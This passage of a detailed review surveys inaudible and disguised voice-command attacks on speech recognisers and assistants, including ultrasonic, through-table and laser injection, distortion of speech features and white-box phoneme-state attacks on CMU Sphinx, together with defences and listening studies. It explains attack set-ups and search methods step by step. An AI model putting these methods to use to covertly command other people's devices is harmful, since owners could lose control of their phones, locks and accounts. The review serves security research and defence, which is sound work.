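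A recogniser might still have rejected speech with this much distortion. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared the MFCC features of the original word "Hey" with those of two recordings, one of the word played aloud and one of it sent as ultrasound. On a common measure of the difference between such features, the audible recording scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic one 7.6. Recognition typically works when the score is below 8, so the ultrasonic version was only just close enough to the original.

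Song and Mittal (2017) described the same effect in the same month in *Inaudible Voice Commands*. At Princeton, they repeated one command 50 times to each of two devices. An Android phone 3 metres away carried out the command every time, and an Amazon Echo 2 metres away did so 40 times.

### What DolphinAttack could control

The Zhejiang team tested 16 device models, including phones, a watch, a tablet, laptops, an Echo and an Audi car. Together, the devices ran seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. In some trials, the researchers woke the assistant by hand and sent only a command as ultrasound. In others, they used ultrasound to send the wake word. They counted a trial as a success only if the assistant transcribed every word correctly.

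Every model except the iPhone 6 Plus accepted a command, and every assistant that used a wake word responded to it. Distances varied enormously:

| Device | Assistant | Farthest command (cm) | Farthest wake word (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 | 110 |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 | 165 |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 | 164 |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36 | 56 |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 | 12 |
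| Nexus 5X | Google Now | 6 | 11 |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | none | 2 |

Only the first three accepted a command from more than a metre away, and about half of the devices needed the loudspeaker within 30 centimetres. The four Apple devices in the table all ran Siri, so the differences between them come mainly from the hardware. (The recogniser has some effect too. On one iPhone, Siri accepted commands from almost twice as far away as Google's Chrome browser.)

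Background noise reduced the success rate, especially for longer phrases. The researchers played recorded noise around an Apple Watch and sent it the wake phrase "Hey Siri" and a command to turn on airplane mode. At office noise levels (55 to 65 decibels), both worked every time. At café levels (65 to 75 decibels), the wake phrase still worked every time, but the command worked 80 percent of the time. At street levels (75 to 85 decibels), the wake phrase worked 90 percent of the time and the command 30 percent. A command fails if the recogniser gets any word wrong, so noise is more likely to spoil a longer phrase.

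Siri also checked whether the wake phrase sounded like the phone's owner. To test this check, Zhang and colleagues trained an iPhone 4s on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others. Of these, 35 (39 percent) woke the phone. All 89 could give commands once it was awake, since the check covered only the wake phrase. The check was clearly loose, but the 39 percent may not hold for a real person's voice, since all the voices tested were synthetic.

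The team used these methods to start a FaceTime call, put phones into airplane mode and operate the Audi's navigation system. The victim could still notice the screen lighting up or the assistant answering. An attacker could reduce that risk by first sending a command to turn down the volume.

### Why distance is hard

The squared term also explains the short range. In open air, the strength of a sound halves when the distance doubles. An ordinary voice therefore reaches the microphone at half strength, but the hidden copy falls to a quarter because it depends on the square. To double the range, an attacker needs to double the strength of the ultrasound, which takes four times the power. Song and Mittal's measurements fit this well. With about 2.6 times the power, their range to the phone grew from 2.2 to 3.5 metres, a factor of about 1.6, which is roughly the square root of 2.6.

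More power can also give the attacker away, because loudspeakers have a squared term too, and one driven hard enough produces the command as audible sound. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (the same main title as the Princeton paper), Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) reduced the audible sound by dividing the signal's frequencies among 61 loudspeakers, and their attack worked from 7.6 metres. A later version of DolphinAttack controlled an iPhone X from 19.8 metres with 40 loudspeakers.

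Such equipment is hard to hide in a public place. However, *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 76 percent at 8.85 metres with a device that fits in a bag. The attack targeted Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and two Chinese assistants. A structure added to the device absorbs the audible leak and strengthens the ultrasound.

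### Through the table

Another weakness of ultrasound in air is that objects block it. *SurfingAttack* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by sending the command through the table the phone was lying on. A small transmitter under the tabletop made it vibrate, and the vibration reached the phone's microphone, where the squared term recovered the command as before. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and on three of four types of table, and it reached about 9 metres along a metal table. Clutter on the table did not affect it.

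Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone under the table with the transmitter. They first told the phone to lower its volume, then recorded its quiet answers, which made a conversation possible. In one demonstration the assistant read out a text message containing a login code, and in another the attacker held a fraudulent phone call in a synthetic copy of the owner's voice.

Solids distort a signal in a way that air doesn't, because different frequencies travel through a tabletop at different speeds. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation in which speed grows with the square root of frequency. A component at 24 kHz then travels almost 10 percent faster than one at 20 kHz, so parts of the command sent together arrive at different times. SUAD estimates how far away the phone is and uses a neural network to generate a command with the opposite distortion, which the table's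 own distortion roughly cancels.

On six phones, SUAD's wake phrases had median success rates above 89.8 percent, against at most 74 percent for SurfingAttack. The distance at which half the commands still worked was between 113 and 158 centimetres for SUAD, depending on the material, and between 45 and 110 centimetres for SurfingAttack. The comparison is probably a bit unfair to the older SurfingAttack, whose developers had reported a range of 9 metres on metal. Results depend heavily on equipment and power, and a team that reproduces a rival's method has less reason to get the best out of it.

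Both attacks require a device fixed under the right table beforehand and, if the phone checks who spoke the wake phrase, a recording of the owner's voice. These requirements rule out a passing stranger, though perhaps not a colleague or a café regular.

### Light instead of sound

A microphone can produce a voice signal without any sound. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues pointed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied the laser's brightness in step with a recorded command. The microphone's voltage followed the brightness the way it normally follows air pressure.

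To find out why the microphone responded to light, the researchers opened one and aimed the beam at its parts. Light on the small chip that reads the membrane's movement gave the strongest signal, because light striking a semiconductor creates a current. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, that signal disappeared, but light on the membrane still produced one. They suspect that the light makes the membrane vibrate slightly, but they did not determine exactly how much each effect contributes.

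All 17 devices the team tested accepted commands sent by light. Two smart speakers did so from the far end of a 110-metre corridor, with a beam no stronger than that of a legal laser pointer. The phones needed a stronger beam and responded only up to 5 or 10 metres away. In a more realistic trial, the team controlled a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window.

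Many of the connected products did little to limit the harm. Some garage-door openers required no authentication. One smart lock required a spoken PIN but allowed unlimited guesses, so a program that spoke every four-digit code in turn would have opened it in at most 36 hours.

The attacker needs a clear line of sight and very good aim. The success rate also dropped sharply beyond 20 metres. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at that distance, 27 at 25 metres, and none at 27 metres.

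### Blocking the signal before the microphone

Since the squaring happens before the filter, the most direct hardware defence is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this and pointed to the iPhone 6 Plus as evidence that it is possible. They also proposed a circuit that would detect modulated ultrasound before the filter, recover the command from it and subtract that command from the recording. Ordinary speech would remain because it has no matching ultrasound signal.

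Neither idea helps someone who already owns a phone, but a cover for the microphone might. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) designed a 3D-printed cover with small cavities that absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz. Ning is also the first author of the paper on the portable attack described above. The team tried the cover on nine phones and smart speakers against three ultrasonic attacks. It stopped every attempt at the distances where the attacks had been reported to work, and more than 93 percent from half a metre. The devices still recognised all the ordinary commands in the test.

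The cover is opaque, so it should also stop a laser. When the team tested it with a light sensor, no light got through. But Ning and colleagues call such designs bulky and unattractive, and blocking ultrasound can disable functions that rely on it, such as gesture recognition. The cover also wouldn't stop signals injected into the circuits by electromagnetic interference.

A tablecloth is a cheaper defense against attacks through a table. The SurfingAttack team suggested putting the phone on one, SciTechDaily reported, because vibration passes poorly from a hard surface into soft woven fabric.

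SUAD continuously plays a faint jamming signal at around 18 kHz through the phone's own loudspeaker. During normal use, the signal stays far above the speech band. During an attack, the squared term in the microphone's response multiplies the jamming signal by the attacker's carrier. This produces a signal at the difference between their frequencies, which can overlap the hidden command and garble it. In tests from 50 centimetres, SUAD blocked more than 98 percent of attempts by each of three attacks, and the owner's spoken commands still worked.

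Children can hear 18 kHz, as the DolphinAttack paper points out, so a phone that plays it all day isn't silent to everyone. The jamming should also get weaker against high carriers. With a 30 kHz carrier, the difference from the 18 kHz tone would centre on 12 kHz, above the 8 kHz limit of many recognisers. However, Liu and colleagues measured success above 98 percent at every carrier frequency they tried.

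### Looking for traces of the square

Software receives the recording only after the filter has removed the ultrasound, but the ½*v*² term remains. Because a square is never negative, this term pushes the peaks and troughs of the waveform in the same direction, which makes the recording lopsided. The term's average also rises and falls with the loudness of the syllables, which adds a slow wave at a few hertz, far below the pitch of any voice. An attacker can shrink these traces by weakening *v*, since halving *v* quarters *v*², but the command then gets fainter and harder to recognise.

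Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 10 recordings of "Hey Siri", half of them ultrasonic, and tested it on 14 more. It sorted all 14 correctly, which shows that the two kinds of recording differ. But the test was too small to give a good estimate of the error rate, because a detector that misses about a third of attacks could still catch all 7 in the test.

MetaGuardian later tested the detector from Roy and colleagues' 2018 paper, with less encouraging results. The detector measures a recording's power, its lopsidedness and how closely it resembles a delayed copy of itself. The team recorded the same ultrasonic command 30 times on several devices. Lopsidedness, the least stable measure, differed by 81 percent between devices, and the detector accepted the attack as genuine speech on some phones, including the iPhone 14 Pro and the Pixel 8 Pro. The team was promoting a physical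 alternative, so it had an interest in this result. Retuning the detector for each device model might fix the problem, but on a closed system only the manufacturer could do that.

In Sugawara and colleagues' measurements, a 1 kHz tone sent by laser came out with no noticeable distortion, so a detector that looks for the square should find nothing. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) instead proposes a detector for other artefacts of the laser. A device could also compare the signals from its microphones, since sound reaches all of them but a narrow beam reaches only one. None of the devices in the Light Commands tests seemed to require these signals to match. A beam wide enough to cover the whole device might defeat the comparison.

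### Newer devices

The 2025 tests show that ultrasonic commands still worked on fairly recent products. The MetaGuardian paper lists all nine of its devices as susceptible, including the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot. SUAD's six phones included the Samsung Galaxy S24. The evidence for lasers is older, because the MetaGuardian paper measured only whether light passed through its cover, not whether the light could control a device.

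The newest phones in these tests went on sale in 2024, so the results don't show whether models from 2025 and 2026 also respond to ultrasound commands. A software update can add a detector, but it can't remove the squared term from a microphone already in use. The hardware had also shown little sign of improving. In the SUAD tests, the Galaxy S24 was about as easy to attack as the 2015 Galaxy S6.

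## Feature extraction: distorted speech that phones still accept

An ultrasonic command reaches the recogniser as a somewhat distorted voice. Attacks on the next stage, feature extraction, use sounds that everyone in the room can hear, so they stay hidden only if nobody understands the words.

Vaidya and three colleagues at Georgetown University demonstrated such an attack on an Android phone in 2015. Their paper is titled *Cocaine Noodles* because Google's assistant often mistook those words for "OK Google", which is a different kind of error. A year later, the four researchers joined Carlini and others for a larger test.

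### What the features leave out

Carlini and colleagues write the calculation of MFCCs, apart from the derivatives, in one line:

MFCC(*x*) = *C* log(*B* |*Ax*|²)

Here *x* is one frame of samples, *A* performs the Fourier transform, *B* adds up the energy in each mel band, and *C* performs the cosine transform and keeps 13 coefficients. Every step after the Fourier transform except the logarithm loses information.

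The squaring loses the phase, the point in its cycle at which each wave starts. For every frequency, the Fourier transform returns two numbers, *a* and *b*, one for each of its test waves. The software keeps only *a*² + *b*². The pairs (3, 4), (4, −3) and (5, 0) all give 25, so a wave that starts early looks the same as one that starts late. A frame played backwards has the same energy at every frequency as the original.

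Changes within a frame mostly disappear for the same reason. A click has the same mix of frequencies whether it comes early or late in the frame, though the fading at the edges affects its strength. The overlap between frames limits how far an attacker can exploit this, because a change to a sample that two frames share has to work in both.

Adding up the energy in each band loses fine frequency detail. In CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that Carlini and colleagues examined, 257 energies become 40 sums, and energy can shift between neighbouring frequencies without changing the sums much. The cosine step then drops 27 of the 40 coefficients.

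Feature extraction reduces one second of sound from 16,000 samples to roughly 1,300 coefficients. Fixing the coefficients still leaves about 14,700 numbers that can vary, so a huge number of different sounds have almost the same features.

Most of that freedom may not help an attacker, because the features imitate the ear and omit some detail that people also hear poorly. The attacker has to damage details that people use but the features omit. Pitch is one candidate, since *SoK* lists it among the cues that help people follow speech in noise.

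### Rebuilding a command from its features

The attacker starts with an ordinary recording of the command, which can come from a text-to-speech program. Software reduces the recording to features, and runs the calculation backwards to produce a new sound. It can't recover what the features left out, so the new sound contains noise in its place. The attacker can distort the sound further by making the features coarser than usual.

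The attacker then submits the copy to the recogniser. If the transcription is wrong, the attacker makes a finer copy. If the transcription is right, people listen to the copy, and if they understand it, the attacker makes a coarser one. This works only when the recogniser tolerates more distortion than people do, which can vary from phrase to phrase. The attacker doesn't need to know which acoustic model the recogniser uses.

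Vaidya and colleagues prepared five commands for their 2015 test. Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 distorted candidates, and together picked 105 for online workers to transcribe. The team then favoured those the workers found hardest to transcribe. All the final versions worked on a Samsung Galaxy S4 about 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers in a fairly quiet room.

More than 95 percent of workers transcribed the ordinary "OK Google" perfectly. For the distorted version, the median answer had as many phoneme errors as the phrase has phonemes. Answers included "cookie coo coo" and "I can't go back". The difference was smaller for longer commands to call a number or send a text, probably because listeners had more context. Workers also guessed Facebook's web address more often than that of the less popular xkcd.

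These results describe the best examples rather than typical ones, because the team selected sounds partly by how badly workers did on them. However, an attacker needs only one good example.

### The 2016 test on two phones

Carlini and colleagues made the conditions harder. They placed a Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google's assistant, about 3 metres from the loudspeakers in a conference room. Ceiling loudspeakers played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause, 15 decibels quieter than the commands. The phones received each version of each command 40 times.

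Online workers transcribed the same commands, and no worker heard both versions of any command. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcription had the right meaning.

| Command | Phones, ordinary | Phones, distorted | Listeners, ordinary | Listeners, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

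The attack worked very well for "OK Google". Distortion cut listeners' understanding of the phrase to a quarter of what it had been, but the phones recognized it about as often as before (the rise from 90 to 95 percent is only two trials).

Distortion also made the phones much less accurate at recognizing "turn on airplane mode." To use that command, an attacker must first wake the assistant. If the two phrases succeed or fail independently, both get through in about 43 percent of attempts (0.95 × 0.45).

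The 24 percent figure for listeners may understate the risk of discovery because it counts only people who understood the meaning. In 47 percent of the transcriptions, at least half the phonemes were right, and someone who catches half of a command may well realise that it is speech. But the workers could replay the sounds and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a person who hears the sound once, without warning, would probably do worse.

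As mentioned earlier, the attack failed when the phone was more than 3.5 metres from the loudspeaker or the command was less than 5 decibels above the background noise. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the recogniser is designed to discard distant sounds. Within those limits, success rose as the noise fell, and with little background noise the phones often transcribed at least 80 percent of distorted commands correctly.

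Those commands were hand-picked. In a separate test, the team distorted recorded sentences in bulk and sent 27,589 of the distorted recordings to Google's recogniser as files, with no added noise. The recogniser transcribed about 42 percent of them correctly.

### Why "call 911" failed

Nearly all the listeners understood the distorted "call 911" and the phones usually didn't, which is the opposite of how a hidden command should work. Carlini and colleagues blame their own selection process. They already knew the phrase when they judged the candidate by ear, and they wrongly believed it was unintelligible. They say several rounds of tests with outside listeners would have exposed the mistake.

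Knowing what distorted speech says can make it sound clearer. Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2013), in *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, asked 19 people to rate the clarity of degraded words. Words sounded clearer when people had just seen them on a screen. The gain was largest for words that kept a moderate amount of detail, which is roughly the range an attacker has to work in. *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features from electrophysiological responses* reports the same effect for whole degraded sentences, which became much clearer after people read the matching sentence but not after they read a different one.

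But this effect doesn't fully explain what happened, because it should have led the researchers to reject the sound as too easy, and they made the opposite mistake. Perhaps they knew about the effect and overcorrected for it. Carlini and colleagues also suggest that the workers, all US citizens, were primed to recognise "call 911" because the phrase is so common in the United States. That explanation seems to fit the direction of the error better.

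The rise from 87 to 94 percent could be chance, since the figures come from only 81 and 65 transcriptions, each judged by four people. Distortion probably didn't make the phrase easier to understand.

### Altering the recording directly

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, skipped the rebuilding step. They altered the recording itself in four ways that a recogniser should tolerate:

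- They reversed very short slices of it, which roughly preserves the mix of frequencies.
- They gave each frequency a random phase.
- They added loud tones above the speech band, which the filter before feature extraction removes.
- They speeded it up.

Reversal and random phases exploit the information that feature extraction discards. Added tones exploit the filter, and speeding up the audio relies on the recogniser's ability to cope with fast talkers. Reversal worked best. Random phases were less reliable because the attacker doesn't know exactly how the target system performs its Fourier transform.

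The team tested 12 systems. Ten were speech recognisers, including services from Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the other two were Microsoft services that identify speakers by voice. For most recognisers, the team used four short commands, such as "open the door". They left out wake words because manufacturers make their devices especially sensitive to them. That sensitivity may also explain why "OK Google" did so well in 2016.

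They fed the altered recordings to the systems as files and counted a success only if the recogniser transcribed the whole phrase. For every recogniser and phrase they found at least one version that worked, and they collected about 20,000 working recordings in total. With the commercial services, this took fewer than ten attempts. (The paper gives a success rate of 100 percent for each phrase, but that means only that a working version existed. In one set of 20 altered recordings per phrase, about 80 percent worked.)

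Next, they played the most distorted versions through a loudspeaker to a microphone about 30 centimetres away and passed the recordings to seven recognisers. Google's and Microsoft's services transcribed all four commands, IBM's and Houndify's transcribed three, and Wit.ai's transcribed two. Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which the team tested more extensively, transcribed 15 out of 15. A neural version of the open-source recogniser Kaldi failed on all four commands at first, but succeeded on all of them when the team used milder distortion. This set-up was easier for the attacker than the 2016 test, where the distance was 3 metres.

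The speaker-identification services also accepted the altered recordings as the original speaker's voice. Checking for the owner's voice therefore may not stop an attacker who has a suitable recording of the owner.

The paper doesn't include a listening test. Abdullah and colleagues argue that online workers differ too much in age, hearing, first language and equipment for such a test to be conclusive, and that established research on hearing is a better guide. They say that, according to this research, people hear abrupt, discontinuous sound as noise. But without a test, the researchers had to pick the worst-sounding version by ear, an approach that had already gone badly with "call 911".

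An independent study, *The effect of permutations of time samples in the speech waveform* (Gotoh, Tohyama and Houtgast, 2017), provides some of the missing evidence. Listeners heard speech with short slices reversed. As the slices got longer, understanding fell from complete to almost nothing, returned to almost complete, and then collapsed again. Whether reversal hides a command therefore depends heavily on slice length.

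In Abdullah and colleagues' over-the-air test, the shortest slices that worked were close to the length at which Gotoh and colleagues' listeners understood almost nothing for some recognisers, but closer to the length at which understanding had returned for at least one other. The two teams processed the slices differently, so the comparison is rough, but the claim that people couldn't understand the commands looks plausible for some recognisers and doubtful for others.

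### Would a better acoustic model help?

Abdullah and colleagues argue that developers can't easily solve the problem by making the acoustic model more robust, because it receives virtually the same features whether or not someone is attacking. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that if two inputs give the same result at one stage of a network that only passes information forward, no later stage can tell them apart. If the features were identical, an acoustic model that accepted the clean command would also have to accept the distorted one.

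That reasoning holds when the features match exactly, but in these attacks they match only approximately. Reversing several slices within a frame isn't the same as reversing the whole frame, and below a certain slice length none of the recognisers transcribed the commands correctly. The recognisers also differed widely in how much distortion they accepted. Some of this variation may come from differences in their features, which the companies mostly don't disclose, but the acoustic model probably also matters.

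Small differences in the features can be enough to detect an attack. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on MFCCs and other measurements to separate their rebuilt commands from ordinary speech, and it made very few errors.

A better acoustic model could reduce the range of distortions that work, especially if developers train it to reject them, but it can't restore phase or frequency detail that it never receives. Abdullah and colleagues think Kaldi's neural version rejected their first attempts because its training data contained too little noisy speech. If they are right, training a recogniser to cope with more noise, which is usually an improvement, may also make it accept more of the attackers' distorted commands.

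*SoK*, a survey with the same lead author, explains why an attacker would target feature extraction. Attackers can also use a neural network's internals to calculate tiny changes to the audio, but these changes almost never work on another recogniser, even one trained separately with the same design and data. Attacks on feature extraction depend much less on the particular model because many recognisers compute similar features.

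### Recognisers of 2025 and 2026

How far this applies to current recognisers mostly has to be inferred from their design. Those that take mel spectrograms, as Whisper does, skip the cosine transform but still drop the phase and add up energy in bands, so the argument still applies, but the attacker has less room. At 100 frames a second, 80 bands give 8,000 numbers a second and 128 bands give 12,800. By the same rough count as before, that leaves 8,000 numbers free with 80 bands and 3,200 with 128, instead of 14,700.

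Whisper can't accurately transcribe every coarse copy of speech. *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) tested it on speech reduced to noise in a few frequency bands, which preserves only the changes in each band's loudness. With very few bands, Whisper made almost two character errors for every character spoken. People also struggle with such speech, but Sohoglu and colleagues' listeners identified 17 percent of single words from four bands and 68 percent from eight. The two studies used different materials, but their results don't suggest that Whisper tolerates this kind of damage better than people do.

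A recogniser that takes the raw waveform receives phase information, so the argument about fixed features doesn't apply to it. Abdullah and colleagues cite their success against DeepSpeech as evidence that the attack works even without predefined signal processing. But they describe DeepSpeech's input as spectrograms, which normally leave out phase, so the result doesn't show whether the attack would work on raw waveforms.

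In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) tested several networks, including one that takes raw waveforms. On speech with reversed or shuffled slices, the networks began to fail at roughly the same slice lengths as people. This similarity gives attackers less room, but the researchers compared the general shape of the curves, and an attacker needs only one distortion that the machine handles better than people do. In the clearest difference they found, people understood sped-up speech better when short silences restored its original pace, but none of the networks did. This difference is no use for hiding commands because it favors human listeners.

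Newer models still use sound differently from people, at least in one unusual task. *Hearing Like Humans?*, a July 2026 study, examined whether speech language models judge made-up words as round or pointed the way people do. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.43 with the most important acoustic cue, while no cue's correlation with the judgements of four audio-only models reached 0.09. The study didn't test distorted commands.

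If the fixed features are removed, the network may discard information instead. Feather and colleagues took two networks trained to recognise words and, for each, adjusted noise until a chosen stage responded as it did to a recorded word. When they matched a late stage, the network still recognised the word, but listeners mostly couldn't. Making such a sound requires access to the network's internals, and other networks often failed to recognise the word too.

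## The phoneme model: noise built to match a command

The distorted commands in the 2016 phone test all began as recordings of speech. In the other half of the same paper, Carlini and colleagues built sounds without a recording, working directly from the recogniser's internal numbers. The results resemble white noise.

Their target was CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser with the classical design, which uses hidden Markov models for the phonemes and Gaussian mixtures to score each frame. Several programs used Sphinx at the time, including Jasper, an open-source personal assistant. Anyone can download Sphinx, so a white-box attacker can look up the centre and spread of every bell curve in the acoustic model and the phoneme spelling of every word.

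### Aiming at phoneme states

The team first used this knowledge to refine the earlier attack. They took the features of a recorded command and searched for a new sound with the same features. The results were no better, probably because a sound that matches a recording frame by frame also keeps its timing and the rough position of its formants, and people can use both to make out the words.

The improved attack no longer uses a recording. Sphinx outputs a command when the best path through its model visits the command's phoneme states in order, and many different sounds can produce such a path. For "light" (*l ay t*), a sound has to fit nine states, three for each phoneme. Each state has a mixture of eight bell curves, and the attacker can aim at whichever is easiest to reach.

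An artificial frame near the centre of one of a state's bell curves can score far higher than ordinary speech, even if no human mouth would produce it. Suppose the state's real frames follow that curve exactly. A typical frame then misses the centre by about one standard deviation on each of the 39 features, which lowers its score by a factor of e^(39/2), or roughly 300 million, compared with a frame at the exact centre.

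### Four frames instead of a dozen

Carlini and colleagues also made the phonemes very short, aiming for four frames each. In normal speech a phoneme might last a dozen frames, or about 120 milliseconds. The minimum is three, because a path must spend at least one frame in each of the phoneme's three states.

A hidden Markov model doesn't penalize short phonemes. In the earlier example, the probability of staying in a state is 0.8. A path that takes 12 frames to cross three states includes nine stays, which multiply its score by 0.8⁹, or 0.13. A path that takes four frames includes one stay, which multiplies its score by 0.8. Both paths leave a state three times, so this part of the score is about six times higher for the short phoneme. A path spends an average of five frames in each state, but the most probable number is one.

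People do need the time to understand speech. According to *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations* (Ghitza, 2014), listeners follow moderately compressed speech perfectly but get more than half the words wrong at more than three times normal speed. Cutting a phoneme from twelve frames to four compresses it threefold, right at that limit.

People understand sped-up speech better with silences inserted, although silence adds no information about the words. This suggests that listeners need time to process each syllable as well as enough sound to identify it. Ghitza puts the limit on fast speech at about nine syllables a second, based on tests in which eight people typed digits they had heard. Ghitza attributes the limit to a brain rhythm that keeps pace with syllables. The limit is well established, but the explanation is still a hypothesis.

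Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023), in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, tested how well people understand speech that is both fast and short of detail. Their 14 young listeners repeated 99.8 percent of the keywords in Dutch sentences at 6.6 syllables a second, and 41.9 percent at 15.6. When the researchers also replaced the fine detail of the faster sentences with noise in 8 or 16 frequency bands, the sentences became nearly impossible to understand. Adding silences between the syllables improved scores by about 23 percentage points when the detail was intact, but by only 5 points in the version with 8 bands.

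These results help explain the one command that Carlini and colleagues report playing through a loudspeaker, "okay google, take a picture". It has about 17 phonemes and eight syllables. Four frames per phoneme would make 68 frames, but the finished sound had 101 because some words needed longer phonemes before Sphinx recognised them. That is about six frames per phoneme, or eight syllables a second. People can usually follow clear speech at that pace, so speed alone can't explain why they failed to understand this sound. The main reason was probably the combination of speed and missing detail.

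### Searching for the sound

Once the attacker has a list of states, the remaining task is to find samples that fit them. Two things complicate it.

The features of neighbouring frames depend on each other because 26 of the 39 features are derivatives, which Sphinx computes from the frames on either side. The attacker can't choose these derivatives separately, so the attacker's software looks for the sequence of 13 basic coefficients that brings all 39 features as close as possible to the chosen bell curves.

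The other is pruning, in which Sphinx keeps only the 100 best paths as it moves through the recording. A sound that would score best at the end is useless if its opening ranks 101st. The team therefore built the sound one frame at a time, making each frame as good as possible given those before it.

For each new frame, the software has to turn 13 target coefficients back into sound. Frames overlap, so 250 of a frame's 410 samples are already fixed and only 160 are free. The software uses gradient descent. It calculates which small changes to the free samples would bring the coefficients closer to the target, makes those changes, and repeats. When it can't reach the target, it plans the following frames from the coefficients it achieved, so that errors don't build up.

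At first, Sphinx often missed short words when it received the sounds as files. It often transcribed "take a picture" as "take picture" or just "picture". In 10 of 16 listed transcriptions of "text 12345" it dropped the "two", and in 3 more it turned "one two" into "want". It also wrote "for" instead of "four". No change to the sound could have prevented this, because the two words have the same phonemes and, in this set-up, any word could follow any other with equal probability. After the team lengthened the troublesome phonemes, Sphinx recognised more than 90 percent of the phrases.

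### Why a loudspeaker made it harder

None of these files worked when the team played them aloud. Gradient descent had produced waveforms with very large spikes, and a loudspeaker's membrane can't move fast enough to reproduce them. The researchers changed the search to penalise these spikes. They also measured how their loudspeaker and microphone altered the features of many sounds, and used those measurements to predict the effect on a new sound. Even with both changes, Sphinx couldn't transcribe the resulting audio.

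The remaining errors were small, with a correlation of 0.97 between the original sound and its recording for the most important coefficients. A recognizer can still transcribe ordinary speech after changes of this size, perhaps because a normal phoneme lasts twelve frames, so one bad frame affects a much smaller share of it than of a four-frame phoneme.

The attack finally worked when the search included the loudspeaker. The software played a candidate sound, recorded it and compared its features with the target. If a coefficient was too high, the software aimed lower by the same amount and tried again. Making "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours, though nobody had to supervise it. The finished command lasts about a second, and an attacker could reuse it on the same loudspeaker indefinitely.

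The team then played the command 100 times from half a metre away, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times. They had chosen a large room to limit echoes, and there was almost no background noise. In slides for a talk about the paper, Carlini and colleagues list these conditions as limitations and state that the attack does not tolerate background noise. Their black-box test on phones, by contrast, included recorded noise. The Sphinx result therefore shows that the command can still be recognised after passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone, but it is little evidence of how well the attack would work in a living room.

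### What listeners wrote down

Online workers transcribed the white-box commands under the same rules as before, and the researchers judged that only 1 of 377 transcriptions had the right meaning. For recordings of a person speaking, 230 of 310 (74 percent) did. Three quarters of the workers' attempts at the white-box commands shared no word with the real phrase, and 37 of the 377 transcriptions (10 percent) had at least half of the phonemes right.

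A second test measured whether people heard the sounds as speech. Workers listened to an artificial command between two spoken phrases. They transcribed the spoken phrases with 80 percent accuracy, but only 24 percent of them tried to transcribe the command. Carlini and colleagues concluded that most workers believed it was not speech. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a worker who heard garbled speech but couldn't make out a word might also have left it out.

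### Asking easier questions

In *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2022), Johns Hopkins psychologists Lepori and Firestone challenged the idea that people can't understand these sounds. They argue that free transcription is a poor measure of what people perceive, because it requires nearly the whole phrase and records only what they feel sure enough to write down. A person who catches "911" in a burst of noise may fail the test and still know what the phone is about to do. Other research also suggests that people can know more than they can report. For example, people who can't say where a ball released from a swinging string will go may still put a cup in the right place to catch it.

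Lepori and Firestone used the 2016 white-box code to make new clips of familiar phrases such as "laughter is the best medicine". They left out the corrections for loudspeakers to make the clips as hard to understand as possible. People who freely transcribed a selection of the clips got 0.6 percent right after one hearing and none right when they could replay them. By the old standard, these clips were just as unintelligible as the originals.

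They then ran five experiments, each with 100 new people and an analysis plan set in advance. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

In the first experiment, people heard 54 clips forwards and backwards and chose which version contained English. The two versions have the same length, loudness and mix of frequencies. In the second, people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was speech. In the third, people heard a phrase without its last word, such as "it is no use crying over spilled", and chose between the missing word and one from another phrase. The fourth was the same except that the two words appeared only after the clip finished. In the fifth, people heard a simple sum, such as "six minus two", and chose the answer.

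The last column of this table uses a crude model in which a person either knows the answer or tosses a coin. On that assumption, the share of answers known is twice the score minus 100 percent.

| Task | Correct | Known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two clips is speech? | 70.6% | 41% |
| Is this clip speech? | 62.2% | 24% |
| Choose the last word | 67.6% | 35% |
| Choose the last word, options shown afterwards | 67.8% | 36% |
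| Solve the sum | 64.6% | 29% |

All five scores are clearly above chance, so most of these people were extracting something from sounds they couldn't have transcribed. The first two experiments are the weakest evidence for understanding. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and reversing them flips this pattern, so a listener might pick the forward version without making out a word. People in the second experiment were also far from reliable, labelling 63 percent of the forward clips as speech but also 38.5 percent of the reversed ones.

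The missing-word tests require listeners to make out some of the phrase, though one word may be enough, since "crying" or "spilled" suggests "milk". The tests also used only the 20 phrases that people had classified best in the second experiment, so the results probably overstate how well people would do on a random phrase.

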